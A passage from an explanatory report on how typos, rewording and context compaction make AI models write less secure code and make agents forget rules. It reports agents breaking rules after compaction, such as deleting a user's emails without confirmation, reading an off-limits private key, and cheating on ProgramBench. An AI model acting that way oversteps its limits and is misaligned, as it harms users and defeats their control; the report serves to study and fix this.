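The harm also depended on the position of the mutation. It increased through the first third of the prompt, peaked in the middle, where the task is usually described, and decreased towards the end. For most tokens, only a few of the 18 mutations changed the result, so the exact replacement also mattered.

At a few positions, at least 70% of the mutations changed the result. These positions tended to be in input names or in the values of worked examples. In one C task, the function builds a web address from a trusted domain and a subdomain entered by the user. Mutations in the example values led Qwen3-Coder to drop its check of the characters in the subdomain. Without that check, a user could enter `evil.com/` and get `https://evil.com/.example.com`, which leads to the attacker's site.

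In a similar Python task, mutations made the code safer. Garbling "user ID" or the sample value led Qwen3-Coder to add a check that the ID contains only letters and digits, which its original program lacked. Besides adding noise, a mutation to an example can give the model wrong information about the task if the example's input and output no longer match.

### Mutation or chance?

Sternfeld and colleagues ran the main experiment at temperature zero. To check that the results were stable, they generated three programs from each original prompt with each model. Test results varied among the three programs in only 2 of 324 cases. The researchers attribute those differences to rounding in the graphics processors that run the models.

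The published baseline rates imply slightly more variation. For example, DeepSeek-Coder's rate of 21.7% in C fits 13 of 60 programs. If all three programs for each task had given the same result, that count would be a multiple of three. When the functional rates are included, eight of the 15 combinations of model and language have a count that is not a multiple of three, so at least eight sets of three programs probably contained mixed results. Eight sets are only 2.5% of the total, so this kind of random variation cannot explain changes on a large share of the tasks.

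The researchers then repeated the experiment at temperature 0.8, generating ten programs from each original prompt and each altered one. They counted a mutation only if its number of passing programs differed from the original prompt's by more than chance would explain, after correcting for the large number of tests.

The overall pattern was the same as at temperature zero. With ten programs per prompt, only large differences can pass such a test, so some mutations substantially changed the odds of getting secure code rather than just changing the outcome of a single close decision.

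### From random letters to real typing errors

The experiment proves that harmful one-character changes exist, but it doesn't show how common they are, because thousands of attempts can find even very rare ones. Suppose each mutation had a one-in-a-thousand chance of removing a safeguard, independently of the others. Trying 2,000 mutations would then find at least one harmful change for about 86% of prompts, while a developer who made a single one-character error would have a 0.1% chance of removing the safeguard. *ReCode* has the same effect on a smaller scale because it requires a model to solve every version of a prompt.

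The mutations also differ from the errors people make. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, more than 70% of the 52 valid responses said that random character replacement would not occur in real prompts. People are more likely to hit a neighbouring key, repeat a letter or leave one out. V is not next to the comma on a standard keyboard, and "LotY" is not a plausible mistyping of "path".

Sternfeld and colleagues nevertheless describe their mutations as the kind people make through ordinary inattention. They did not test realistic typing errors, but such errors may well do harm about as often as random letters, since the three kinds of mutation had similar effects.

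In the archive example, neither version of the prompt mentioned a path check, and DeepSeek-Coder had added one without being asked. The result shows that a safeguard the model adds unprompted can be unstable. It does not show how reliably a model follows a stated constraint, such as "only if the file lies inside the invoices folder", when there is a typing error elsewhere in the prompt. A stated constraint is probably more reliable, although StarCoder's program for counting characters failed to meet one after a word in the prompt was repeated.

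A typing error that changes a requirement, such as "now" for "not", is closer to a deletion than to instability. Some of the whole-token replacements may have changed requirements this way, because a similar token can have a different meaning.

The experiment did not include the leading commercial models. It needed many thousands of programs from each model and access to the model's internal state, which the researchers used to partly predict whether the code would be secure. Newer models may be more stable, but more capable models have not consistently been so. In the tests by Akli and colleagues, typing and formatting errors lowered GPT-5-mini's HumanEval score by three percentage points, while the scores of several weaker models fell less or rose.

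Models often leave out path checks even when the prompt has no typing errors. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that, given error-free prompts for path-traversal tasks, all the newest models except the flagships from OpenAI and DeepSeek omitted the safeguard in at least half of their working programs.

Correcting a typing error is also a small edit, and it can make the code more or less secure. A developer's check of the code written from the original prompt does not cover the code that the model writes from the corrected one.

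## Why does a model leave out a safeguard when the request barely changes?

The cause probably depends on the edit. When an edit deletes a requirement, the model writes the code it usually would, which is often insecure. Several experiments support this explanation. When an edit keeps every requirement, as most typing errors do, it may change a choice that was already close. This is plausible, but the experiments on small edits did not measure how close the choices were. Two other ideas have weaker support: that the model makes some decisions before it writes any code, and that it uses some parts of a prompt more than others.

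### Close choices

Suppose that at one point in a program the model can continue in a safe way or an unsafe way. It gives each continuation a score, and *g* is the safe score minus the unsafe one. At temperature *T*, the probability of the safe continuation is

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

At temperature zero the model always picks the option with the higher score, so only the sign of *g* matters. The table shows the effect of an edit that lowers *g* by 0.2.

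| Gap before and after the edit | P(safe) at T = 1 | P(safe) at T = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 → −0.1 | 52.5% → 47.5% | 100% → 0% |
| 3.0 → 2.8 | 95.3% → 94.3% | 100% → 100% |

These hypothetical numbers show how the same small change can reverse one decision but barely affect another.

A model's top two choices for the next token sometimes have nearly equal scores. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran models on identical prompts at temperature zero, using two 16-bit number formats that round differently. The small model TinyLlama wrote different text for 59 of 100 maths problems. In those 59 cases, the median gap between the top two scores was about 0.00001, and 30 were exact ties. When the text stayed the same, the median gap was 5.9. A single changed token often altered everything after it. Changing a letter in the prompt should disturb the scores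 far more than rounding does, so it could change the model's choice even when the gap is wider.

The formula also explains why only some choices are sensitive to small changes in *g*. At *T* = 1, lowering *g* by 0.1 reduces the probability by about 2.5 percentage points when it is near 50%, but by only about half a point when it is near 95%. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports a similar pattern for rounding errors, which noticeably affected token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but hardly affected those near 0 or 1.

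Typing errors have a similar effect, at least in multiple-choice questions. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, tested six models on French questions after adding typing errors or removing accents or apostrophes. In every model, right answers turned wrong most often in the quarter of questions where the model's top two answers had been closest in probability before the edit.

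However, different code is not necessarily less secure. On HumanEval's coding problems, Du and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical code in both number formats only 26.2% of the time, but the pass-or-fail result agreed for 97.6% of the problems. Most of the close choices apparently concerned details that did not affect the tests, though the experiment did not check security.

Most insecure code does not seem to come from close choices between safe and unsafe versions. Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026) collected 63,684 programs for *SPLASH*, a method of finding flaws in generated code. The programs came from 12 models, each of which attempted 899 tasks about six times per task. For 86% of the programs that worked but were insecure, the other attempts at the task were all insecure too. If safe and unsafe code had been equally likely, even two other attempts would both be insecure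 only a quarter of the time.

In one example, DeepSeek-Coder (6.7B) passed a user's expression to the unsafe function `eval`. The model was most uncertain several lines earlier, while writing a list of forbidden words.

This evidence concerns code that was insecure from the start. In the few programs that a small edit turns from secure to insecure, the model may still have been almost equally likely to generate either version. If one version was much more likely in the other programs, that would explain why most mutations made no difference.

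The mutation experiment at temperature 0.8 is harder to explain this way, because some mutations substantially changed the odds of secure code. At that temperature, moving *g* from 0.1 to −0.1 lowers the probability of safe code only from 53% to 47%. For the share of safe programs to fall from 90% to 20%, *g* would have to drop from about 1.8 to about −1.1.

A model may leave out a safeguard partly because safeguards rarely depend on one token. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) attributes most vulnerabilities to larger gaps in the code, such as missing logic or insufficient checks. *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) describes generation as a path through a tree of possible programs and traces each vulnerability to a branching point. But it notes that real flaws often result from logic spread over many lines.

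The archive example shows how a choice that isn't about security can lead to an insecure program. The secure version begins with `try`, which opens a block for handling errors, and the insecure version begins by checking whether the archive exists. Only the secure version goes on to check the paths. Small changes in the probabilities of several such choices could add up to a large change in the probability of the whole program.

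### What the model writes by default

After a deletion, the model has to fill the gap, and the shortest code that works often has no safeguard, as in the invoice example. In an example from Rahman and colleagues, a model that has to hash a password may write an unsalted SHA-256 hash, which runs and passes its unit test. The safer alternative, the password-hashing function bcrypt with a random salt, is rarely among the likely continuations.

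Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet requirements that the prompt doesn't state. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated only ten of the 20 requirements for its task. The researchers then checked answers from GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B against all 20.

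In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. That share was highest for formatting requirements, at 70.7%. It was 22.9% for conditional requirements, such as that a travel adviser should warn about the weather, which apply only in certain situations. Rules such as "only if the file lies inside the invoices folder" are also conditional, and they matter only for requests that an ordinary user never makes.

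Models did better on requirements taken from developers' existing prompts, meeting 65.2% of them by default. Developers therefore often state things that the model would do anyway. Someone who removes several such phrases without harm may conclude that trimming is safe, and then delete a requirement that the model does not meet by default.

Models also met unstated requirements less consistently. When the rest of the prompt changed, compliance with a requirement varied more than twice as much if the prompt didn't state it. When the model was updated, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. After one update, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce skimmable text with the same prompts.

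None of these tasks involved writing secure code, so the percentages do not apply to it. But the instability helps explain the archive example, where the prompt contained no request for the path check.

The defaults depend heavily on the task. Rahman and colleagues collected programs written from prompts that never mentioned a particular security requirement. Among the programs that worked, the task explained 57% of the variation in whether the code was insecure, and the model explained only 6%. The strongest models still had much safer defaults. Of their working programs, 6% from Claude Opus 5 and 8% from GPT-5.6 Sol failed the security tests, compared with 24% to 60% for the open models.

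A model that writes unsafe code by default may still have the relevant security knowledge. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal activity on matched pairs of secure and insecure code, and used the average difference to identify a pattern associated with security. This pattern often reflected the flaw even as the models wrote insecure code. Strengthening the pattern during generation made the code more secure.

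Yan and Yao (2026) used the same method in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on tasks that risk unsafe deserialisation, in which a program rebuilds objects from untrusted data. Adding one internal pattern for safety and another for correctness lowered the vulnerability rate from 64.7% to zero, and a language model judged 94.1% of the programs correct. Llama could evidently write safe code for these tasks, but usually did not without the added patterns.

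An instruction can bring out this ability too. Rahman and colleagues had a model review the `eval` program under two instructions, one about readability and style, the other about security. Just after `eval`, the model gave the program's own next token a probability of 51% under the style instruction. Under the security instruction, it gave that token less than 1% and favoured code that parses the expression safely. If *g* compares any other continuation with the program's own token, the change of instruction raised *g* by more than 4.5, over 20 times the push in the illustration above. Reviewing finished code is easier than writing it, but the example shows how much a stated purpose can change the probabilities a model assigns to code.

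The idea that models fill gaps in a prompt with the code they usually write also fits the finding that vaguer prompts lead to more insecure code, especially when the missing details include who may do what. If this explanation is right, deleting a security requirement should do little harm when the model's usual code is already safe, and serious harm when the requirement calls for code the model doesn't usually write.

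### Decisions made before the first line

Sternfeld and colleagues investigated whether a model's internal state indicates how its code will turn out before the model writes any. As a model reads a prompt, each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token. The researchers took one layer's list for the last token of each mutated prompt and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from it whether the resulting program would be both functional and secure.

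They trained a separate probe for each combination of model, language and weakness type in which at least 10% of the mutations had changed the result. They set aside 20% of the data for the final test.

The score is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the probe correctly ranks two randomly chosen mutated prompts, one that led to secure, working code and one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

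The average was about 0.70 for each of the three main models, but it varied with the weakness:

| Group | What the usual fix changes | Mean AUC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input handling, such as SQL injection and path traversal | Adds a check or conversion before the program uses the input | 0.753 | 0.640–0.857 |
| Secure defaults, such as weak keys and predictable salts | Sets one value or option to a safer choice | 0.674 | 0.584–0.761 |

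Each group contains nine weaknesses. When every weakness in one group is paired with every weakness in the other, the input-handling weakness has the higher AUC in 68 of the 81 pairs. If the groups did not really differ, the probability of a result at least this strong would be 0.009.

The researchers suggest that a model decides the overall structure of a function early, including whether it will contain a path check, but can choose a single value, such as a key size, when it reaches that point in the code. If so, a small prompt edit might remove a path check by changing the plan, and weaken a key by changing one later choice.

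The evidence for this is limited because the researchers sorted only 18 weaknesses, and did so by hand. Moving just resource exhaustion, which had the highest score, to the other group would raise the p-value to about 0.05. However, the researchers left in place two weaknesses that fit their theory poorly, which suggests they did not adjust the groups to improve the result.

The probes also predicted function and security together, so a high score may partly reflect how well they predict which mutations break the program. Probes for function alone differed similarly between the groups, averaging 0.731 and 0.675. Each probe was also trained on many mutations of the same prompt, so it may have learned which words are risky to change in that prompt rather than a general sign of insecure code.

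A low score also doesn't show that the outcome was still undecided. At temperature zero, the prompt determines almost the whole program, including the size of a key. The score measures how easily a simple classifier can predict the outcome from one layer. Sternfeld and colleagues propose testing this more directly by training probes on the model's state while it writes the code. If their explanation is right, predictions for the secure-defaults group should improve markedly, while those for input handling should stay about the same.

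Reading a decision from a model's internal state also does not show what caused it. Yan and Yao trained probes to tell secure code from vulnerable code, and probes on the best layers were 71% to 87% accurate. They then switched off individual attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in the text, and measured how much the model's preference for the safe version changed. A probe's accuracy on a head had almost no correlation with that head's effect on the preference.

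### Position in the prompt

Cicalese and colleagues partly attribute their results on deleted phrases to the phrases' position in the prompt. They connect the Python results with the "lost in the middle" effect, and argue that a model attends closely to the end of a prompt, so removing text there is especially harmful.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) reported that effect in *Lost in the Middle*. They gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. The models did best when it came first or last. When it was in the middle, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could fall by more than 20%, and in the worst cases it was lower than the 56.1% the model scored with no documents.

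The experiment always included the document with the answer, so it shows how well models use text in different positions but not what happens when the text is removed. The two questions are related, because deleting text that a model ignores should change nothing. But the harm from a deletion also depends on what the text says and what the model does without it. A model could pay close attention to a final sentence about the colour of a button, and deleting that sentence would not make the code less secure.

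The results also don't fit well with the idea that both ends of a prompt matter most. If that were so, deletions at both ends should do the most harm in every language. Using the same prompts, Cicalese and colleagues found the raised risk when deletions came at the end for Python and at the beginning for Java. They did not measure attention inside the models, and differences between the tasks may account for much of the pattern.

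Length is another problem, because the inputs in the document experiment ran to thousands of tokens, while the descriptions in the coding prompts had at most 100. The effect also varies between models and lengths. *HELMET* (2024) tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally favoured text near the end. In long inputs, they often used information from the middle better than from the start.

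In the mutation experiment, the middle of the prompt was the part most sensitive to changes, probably because of its content. A simple reading of "lost in the middle" would predict that changes there do little harm.

A direct test would put one constraint, such as the path restriction for invoices, at the beginning, middle and end of otherwise identical prompts, and compare each version with a prompt that lacks it. If attention explains the harm from deletion, the constraint should make the least difference in the middle.

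### Which edits each explanation covers

Default-filling applies when the prompt loses a requirement, including through automatic compression or a typing error. It also applies to safeguards that the prompt never requested, which any edit can disturb.

Close choices between safe and unsafe code are the better explanation for the effects of paraphrases and of typing errors that leave the meaning clear. A small edit can change such a choice in either direction, so some programs should become safer as others become less safe. That would fit the nearly constant average vulnerability rate after paraphrasing.

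The probe results concern when an edit takes effect, and they could apply to any of the four kinds. If a model plans its input checks before it starts writing, a prompt edit can remove a check before there is any code to inspect.

A constraint's position in the prompt matters when an edit moves it, as when a paraphrase reorders a long prompt. Position may also matter when compression keeps a constraint but changes the text around it.

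## What is lost when software shortens the prompt?

Software that shortens a prompt tends to keep the task and lose the conditions attached to it. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions in which an agent had replaced its history with a summary. The summaries dropped 6% of the features users had specified, but 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone.

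Careful shortening can avoid this loss. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang (2026) reduced written constraints to less than a third of their length, and models followed them as often as before.

These studies measure whether instructions survive and whether models then follow them. They do not test the resulting code for vulnerabilities, so any conclusion about code security is an inference.

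### Deleting predictable words

A token-pruning compressor removes some tokens from a prompt and leaves the rest in their original order. According to *SecurityLingua* (2025), the compressor scores the importance of each token and removes those with the lowest scores. Selective Context and LLMLingua are two well-known examples.

One common score measures how predictable a token is. If a small language model gives a token probability *p* based on the preceding words, the token carries −log₂ *p* bits of information. A token with probability 1/2 carries one bit, and one with probability 1/1000 carries about ten. The compressor deletes the tokens with the fewest bits because a reader could have guessed them. LLMLingua-2, a later version, instead uses a small model trained to classify each token as one to keep or delete.

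The invoice prompt might come out like this (a constructed example):

> Flask endpoint signed-in user download invoices file name, file inside invoices folder.

Most of the content words remain, but "their own" and "only if" are gone. The last phrase could now be read as a condition to enforce or just a description of where the files are. Many constraints depend on short, common words such as "only", "not" and "unless", which can be easy to predict from context.

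In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used LLMLingua-2 to compress long histories that each contained one standing instruction. Almost none of the instructions survived. But the researchers set LLMLingua-2 to cut about 100,000 tokens to 500, to match the length of summaries written by language models. Its default setting would have left more than 10,000 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about milder compression.

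### Rewriting by a cheaper model

Companies that sell access to large models charge by the token, so some tools have a small model on the developer's own computer rewrite each prompt before the large model receives it. *Local-Splitter* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) tested such a tool for coding agents.

The small model first shortens the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application puts before the conversation. It does this once per session and can reduce several thousand tokens to about 400. Before each call to the large model, it also shortens the chat history and any retrieved documents. Its instructions are to remove filler and repetition but to copy file paths, variable names, error messages and numbers exactly. They do not require it to copy conditions or prohibitions exactly.

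Having the small model rewrite prompts saved 19% to 22% of the large model's tokens on three of four kinds of work, but slightly increased token use on ordinary chat. The small model sometimes dropped an important detail. In one kind of failure, it dropped a file path it had been told to keep, and the large model's answer got worse. The small model is probably at least as likely to drop a condition that its instructions don't mention.

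The experiment used only ten synthetic requests for each kind of work and a 4-billion-parameter model in place of the commercial one. Agyemang and colleagues also compared answer quality, but only for rewriting combined with another cost-saving method. They did not check security.

### Compacting a long session

A coding agent's session grows as the agent adds messages, file contents and the output of commands. Eventually it approaches the context window, the maximum number of tokens that the model can read at once. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe what OpenAI's agent Codex does next:

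1. Codex tracks the length of the session against a threshold somewhat below the context window.
2. When the session crosses the threshold, Codex sends the whole history to the model with a fixed instruction to summarise it.
3. The summary replaces the history.
4. The agent continues from the summary, and the session grows until it reaches the threshold again.

Most popular agents work in a similar way, though some try simpler steps before summarizing. Claude Code can shorten large tool outputs, and the open-source agent OpenCode can delete old ones.

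The agent usually keeps the full history in storage, but the model no longer receives it. Rereading it for every request would be expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that summarising 800,000 tokens of history into 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13, and that writing the summary would take about 26 minutes.

The next compaction starts from the previous summary, so a constraint that the first summary omitted stays missing unless the user repeats it or the agent finds it in a file. The model also writes the summary before it receives the user's next request, so it cannot use that request to decide which rules to keep. Codex shows users a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

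*TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding-agent workloads, found at least one compaction in 9.7% of sessions (18.4% for Codex and 4.5% for Claude). Sessions with any compaction averaged 3.7. Most compactions happened while the agent was working by itself, so a user could easily miss them.

### Shortening that loses nothing

Tang compared three ways of writing the same engineering constraints, such as which framework to use and which libraries to avoid. In one task, sentences such as "Use TypeScript with React" became a row of tags:

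```
[L]TS [F]React [Y]CSS_MODULES [!Y]NO_TW
```

The letters stand for the language, the framework and the styling method, and the exclamation mark means that what follows is prohibited, in this case the styling library Tailwind. Averaged over 12 tasks, the constraints took up 428 characters as full sentences, 154 as short phrases and 122 as tags. The tags shortened the constraints by 71% but the whole prompt by only about 25%, because the rest of it stayed the same.

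In the main test of compliance, one model call designed each program, a second wrote it and a third reviewed it. Automatic checks then tested whether the code met six constraints. Over 247 runs, the programs met 97.2% of the constraints when they were written as tags, 96.3% when they were written as short phrases and 97.0% when they were written as full sentences. The confidence interval for the difference between tags and full sentences excludes differences larger than about three percentage points.

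Compliance depended much more on whether a constraint went against the model's usual way of doing a task. The programs met 99.8% of the ordinary constraints but 90.5% of those that did. On one web task, 19 of 21 programs broke a ban on inline CSS, and the wording made no consistent difference. In a follow-up with eight other unusual constraints, Claude Opus met seven of them every time. It broke the eighth, a ban on Python's `urllib` library, in all nine programs because it used part of the library to parse URLs.

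This fits the idea that models fall back on the code they usually write. If so, abbreviating a constraint does little harm when the model readily follows it. Spelling the constraint out also makes little difference if the model usually writes code that violates it.

The same could be true of security constraints, but few of Tang's constraints concerned security, and he warns that his results may not extend to them. The tags were also written by hand, so they show what deliberate shortening can achieve, whereas an automatic compressor has no list of what it must keep. A similar handwritten line for the invoice endpoint might read `[AUTH]SIGNED_IN [OWNER]SELF_ONLY [PATH]INVOICES_ONLY`, which is much shorter than the original and keeps all three constraints.

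### What summaries leave out

Wang and colleagues studied side constraints, which are instructions about how to carry out a task. An example is "don't act until I tell you to", said to an agent that is suggesting which emails to delete. Removing a side constraint leaves the goal intact but changes what the agent may do.

The researchers wrote 15 such instructions and placed them, one at a time, in the first user message of histories about 100,000 tokens long. They then compacted each history, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the result still contained the instruction. A person who checked 50 of these judgements agreed with all of them.

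They tested six compactors: one that keeps only the last five turns, LLMLingua-2, and four that pair an open model with a summarising prompt. One of the two summarising prompts was general, and the other included a heading for constraints and preferences. They also tested GPT-5.4-mini on histories of 220,000 tokens. The table shows how often the instruction survived in each kind of history.

| Compactor | Agent using tools | Web research | Chat |
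|---|---|---|---|
| Last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4, general prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3, general prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss, general prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss, prompt with constraints heading | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, general prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompt with constraints heading | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

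Wang and colleagues report an average of 17%, which matches the mean of all eight rows. Without GPT-5.4-mini, the mean is 6%. Results also varied widely by setting, with the same model and prompt keeping 98% of the instructions in one and 6.7% in another.

The chat histories were unusually difficult. Each joined about 128 separate conversations, so an instruction from the first could easily look out of date by the end. Retention also depended on length, and reached about 90% with 10,000-token histories from tool-using agents.

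Instructions near the end of the history survived more often. With gpt-oss and the constraints heading, the retention rate for tool-using agents was 36% when the instruction came at the start, 57% in the middle and 80% at the end. This differs from the "lost in the middle" pattern. Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference is due to closeness to the summary request, which comes last. In the same setting, calling an instruction important raised retention from 24% to 38% when it did not specify how long it applied.

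The most relevant test for programming used 126 constraints from real GitHub issues and the coding-agent sessions that tried to resolve those issues. No compactor kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. Even so, a model asked to choose between two next steps picked the compliant one 80% to 86% of the time after compaction, compared with 93% to 98% when the researchers added the constraint back. The model might have chosen many of the compliant steps anyway, but the researchers could not check this because they had no version of the sessions without the constraints.

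Salle and colleagues found much better retention in the 44 sessions with real users. They had a language model list the constraints still in force just before a compaction and check the next summary for each of them. Of 269 constraints, 81% survived, or 75.5% according to a second judge. The losses differed sharply by type:

| Type of constraint | Share lost |
|---|---|
| Features to build | 6.2% |
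| How the agent should work | 35.9% |
| What the agent should not do or change | 36.8% |

The last figure would fit 7 of 19 constraints or 14 of 38, so it is imprecise. Overall retention was probably higher because these constraints belonged to the work in progress and more than a third of them described features, whereas Wang and colleagues put one unrelated instruction at the start of a long history.

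Security constraints can belong to any of these types. "Customers can download only their own invoices" describes a feature, "Ask me before you add a library" is about how to work, and "don't change the login code" is about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues did not count security constraints separately, but their results suggest that a summary is more likely to lose the second and third of these instructions than the first.

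### When a missing rule leads to a violation

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested how often agents break a rule after compaction. In each of nine tasks, the agent receives a rule, works through a long series of harmless requests, and then gets a request that it can fulfil only by breaking the rule. Chen ran each task three times with each of seven models and checked the agent's final action automatically.

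No model broke a rule when it could see the full history. After one compaction, models broke the rule in 30% of runs. The rate ranged from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Agents that never received a rule performed the prohibited action in 47% of runs.

For DeepSeek-V4, the rate was 59% after compaction (16 of 27 runs) and 37% with no rule at all (10 of 27). Chen concludes that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, but the difference could be chance.

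The violations depended on whether the rule was still in the summary. Three language models judged, by majority vote, whether the rule had survived in each of 81 compacted histories. The agents broke the rule in none of the 18 cases where it had survived and in 40% of the 63 where it had not. Chen also edited the summaries directly. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when he put it back. The model obeyed the rule throughout a long history without compaction, so length alone does not explain the violations.

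GLM-5.1's good record came from its summaries. When it continued from a summary by DeepSeek-V4, it broke the rule in 53% of runs. When DeepSeek-V4 continued from a summary by GLM-5.1, its violation rate fell from 93% to 13%. Changing the model that writes the summaries could therefore change how well an agent follows rules, even if the agent itself stays the same.

Compaction increased violations most for rules that an organisation had chosen for itself, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to deploy only in one region. Violations of these rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for widely shared safety norms, such as not deleting a production database, which models already tend to follow without a reminder. A rule about who may see which invoice is also specific to one application, so it is probably closer to the spending limit than to a shared norm.

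Shorter summaries and repeated summarizing also increased violations. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. In a separate test, violations reached 78% after four rounds of compaction.

These results concern agents' actions, such as sending an email or running a database command, not the code they write. Some of these actions affect security. For example, compaction made agents 10 percentage points more likely to read a private key that the rule had put off limits. Other rules, such as writing emails only in English, have nothing to do with security.

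Wang and colleagues found the same link in a more natural setting. Their experiment follows a real incident from February 2026, in which an agent deleted a user's emails even though she had told it to confirm before acting. In the experiment, an agent reviewed an inbox and suggested emails to delete, with instructions not to act until told. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 of them when it received a neutral message such as "continue".

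The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them (37%). When the summary kept the instruction, the agent deleted emails in 2 of 25 sessions (8%). Keeping a rule in the summary greatly reduces violations but does not prevent them all.

### Why task scores can stay level

Salle and colleagues show why frequent compaction can lose something important even when an agent's test scores stay the same.

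One benchmark, ProgramBench, asks an agent to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and behaviour. The prompt sets three rules: the agent must not copy the original, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. On average, the first summary lacked 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth lacked 1.93 and the thirtieth lacked 2.65. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51 rules on average, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Part of the rise from earlier to later summaries may come from this difference between models, because the GPT models compacted more often and so supplied most of the later summaries.

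The loss of rules was not apparent from the scores. Salle and colleagues varied the length at which compaction began from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. As the length increased, GPT-5.4's average number of compactions per run fell from 15 to 2, but its scores stayed about the same. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with frequent compaction on a benchmark for reproducing research papers. On ProgramBench, however, its scores stayed roughly level even though its summaries had lost nearly all the rules.

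An agent can recover much of what a summary omits, such as which functions exist, by reading the files it has already written. It can't recover a ban on using the internet this way, because the code doesn't record the ban. The tests also run the finished program without checking how the agent produced it, so the program would get the same score whether or not the agent followed the rules.

Suppose an agent building the customer portal from the invoice example writes the invoice endpoint, including the path check, before compaction. The summary then records that invoices are finished and receipts come next. The agent may still copy the path check from the existing code for the receipts. But suppose the user had also said never to write customers' names to the server's log, and the agent has not yet written any logging code. If the summary omits this rule, the agent can't learn it from the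 files, and the receipts will download correctly whether or not names are logged.

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps the information needed to continue the task, and can drop a prohibition because the task can continue without it, though not correctly. They did not test this explanation. Their summarising prompt already asked for constraints that should persist, so the prohibitions were not lost for lack of an instruction to keep them.

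The ProgramBench experiment also doesn't show that losing the rules made agents cheat. Cheating began before the first compaction, and an agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to include that rule in a summary. Chen's experiment with edited summaries is much better evidence that a missing rule causes violations.

### Putting the constraint back

Researchers have tried to keep a constraint through compaction by changing the summary, or by storing the constraint separately and adding it back afterwards.

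| Remedy | Tested by | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for all constraints in the summary | Wang and colleagues | Instructions kept in chat histories, gpt-oss and Qwen3 | 1.3% and 3.3% | 24.8% and 37.6% |
| Repeat the instruction after compaction | Wang and colleagues | Sessions with unauthorised deletions | 30% | 13% |
| Keep a separate list of constraints | Wang and colleagues | Instructions kept, three kinds of history | 1.1% to 11.6% | 90.3% to 95.1% |
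| Reinsert the exact rule after every compaction | Chen | Runs that broke the rule | 30% | 0% |

Asking for the summary to include constraints helped, but most were still lost. Repeating the instruction also helped only partly in the inbox experiment. In at least one session, the summary dropped the instruction and described the task as deleting emails, when the user had asked for suggestions. A repeated instruction then conflicts with the summary's false description of the task.

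Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message as it arrived and record any lasting instruction in a separate list. The software attached this list to every new summary. The agent's model then chose the compliant option in 93% to 96% of two-option test questions, compared with about 54% from the summary alone, which is little better than guessing. Processing a whole history took at most 13 seconds.

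Chen calls his version constraint pinning. The software exempts the rule from compaction and reinserts it word for word after each summary, which added about 47 tokens. Agents completed 99% of permitted actions with the pinned rule, compared with 90% when the rule was part of the full history, so pinning did not make them too cautious.

Where the rule sits in the session can also affect whether compaction leads to violations. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which the software preserved. Violations rose by 50 points when the same rule came from the user and by 45 points when it came from the agent's stored memory. A compactor that always kept the oldest turn also prevented violations, because that turn contained the rule.

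Salle and colleagues tried saving the full history to a file so that the agent could look up anything it had lost, but found no improvement in task scores. An agent also has little reason to search for a rule it does not know is missing.

Putting constraints back into a prompt helps only if they have been lost. In a small test by Tang, one model wrote a design document and another wrote the code from it. Repeating the original constraints to the second model made no detectable difference, apparently because the design document had preserved them.

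The separate list may work less well for security constraints than these figures suggest. In the tests, every instruction began with "For the rest of this session", which made it easy to recognise. The small model was also told to ignore instructions that applied only to the current task. "Only if the file lies inside the invoices folder" is such an instruction, so the model might leave it off the list, and it would then survive only if the ordinary summary included it.

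Pinning requires an explicitly stated rule. If a developer asks for a payment function without mentioning negative amounts, the software has no rule about them to pin.

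## Do models trained to write secure code withstand rewording?

If a model learned during training to write secure code, the safeguards in its code should depend less on the wording of the prompt. Researchers have tested this mainly on small, older models, with mixed results. Nobody has yet shown that a current model trained this way keeps writing secure code when the prompt is reworded.

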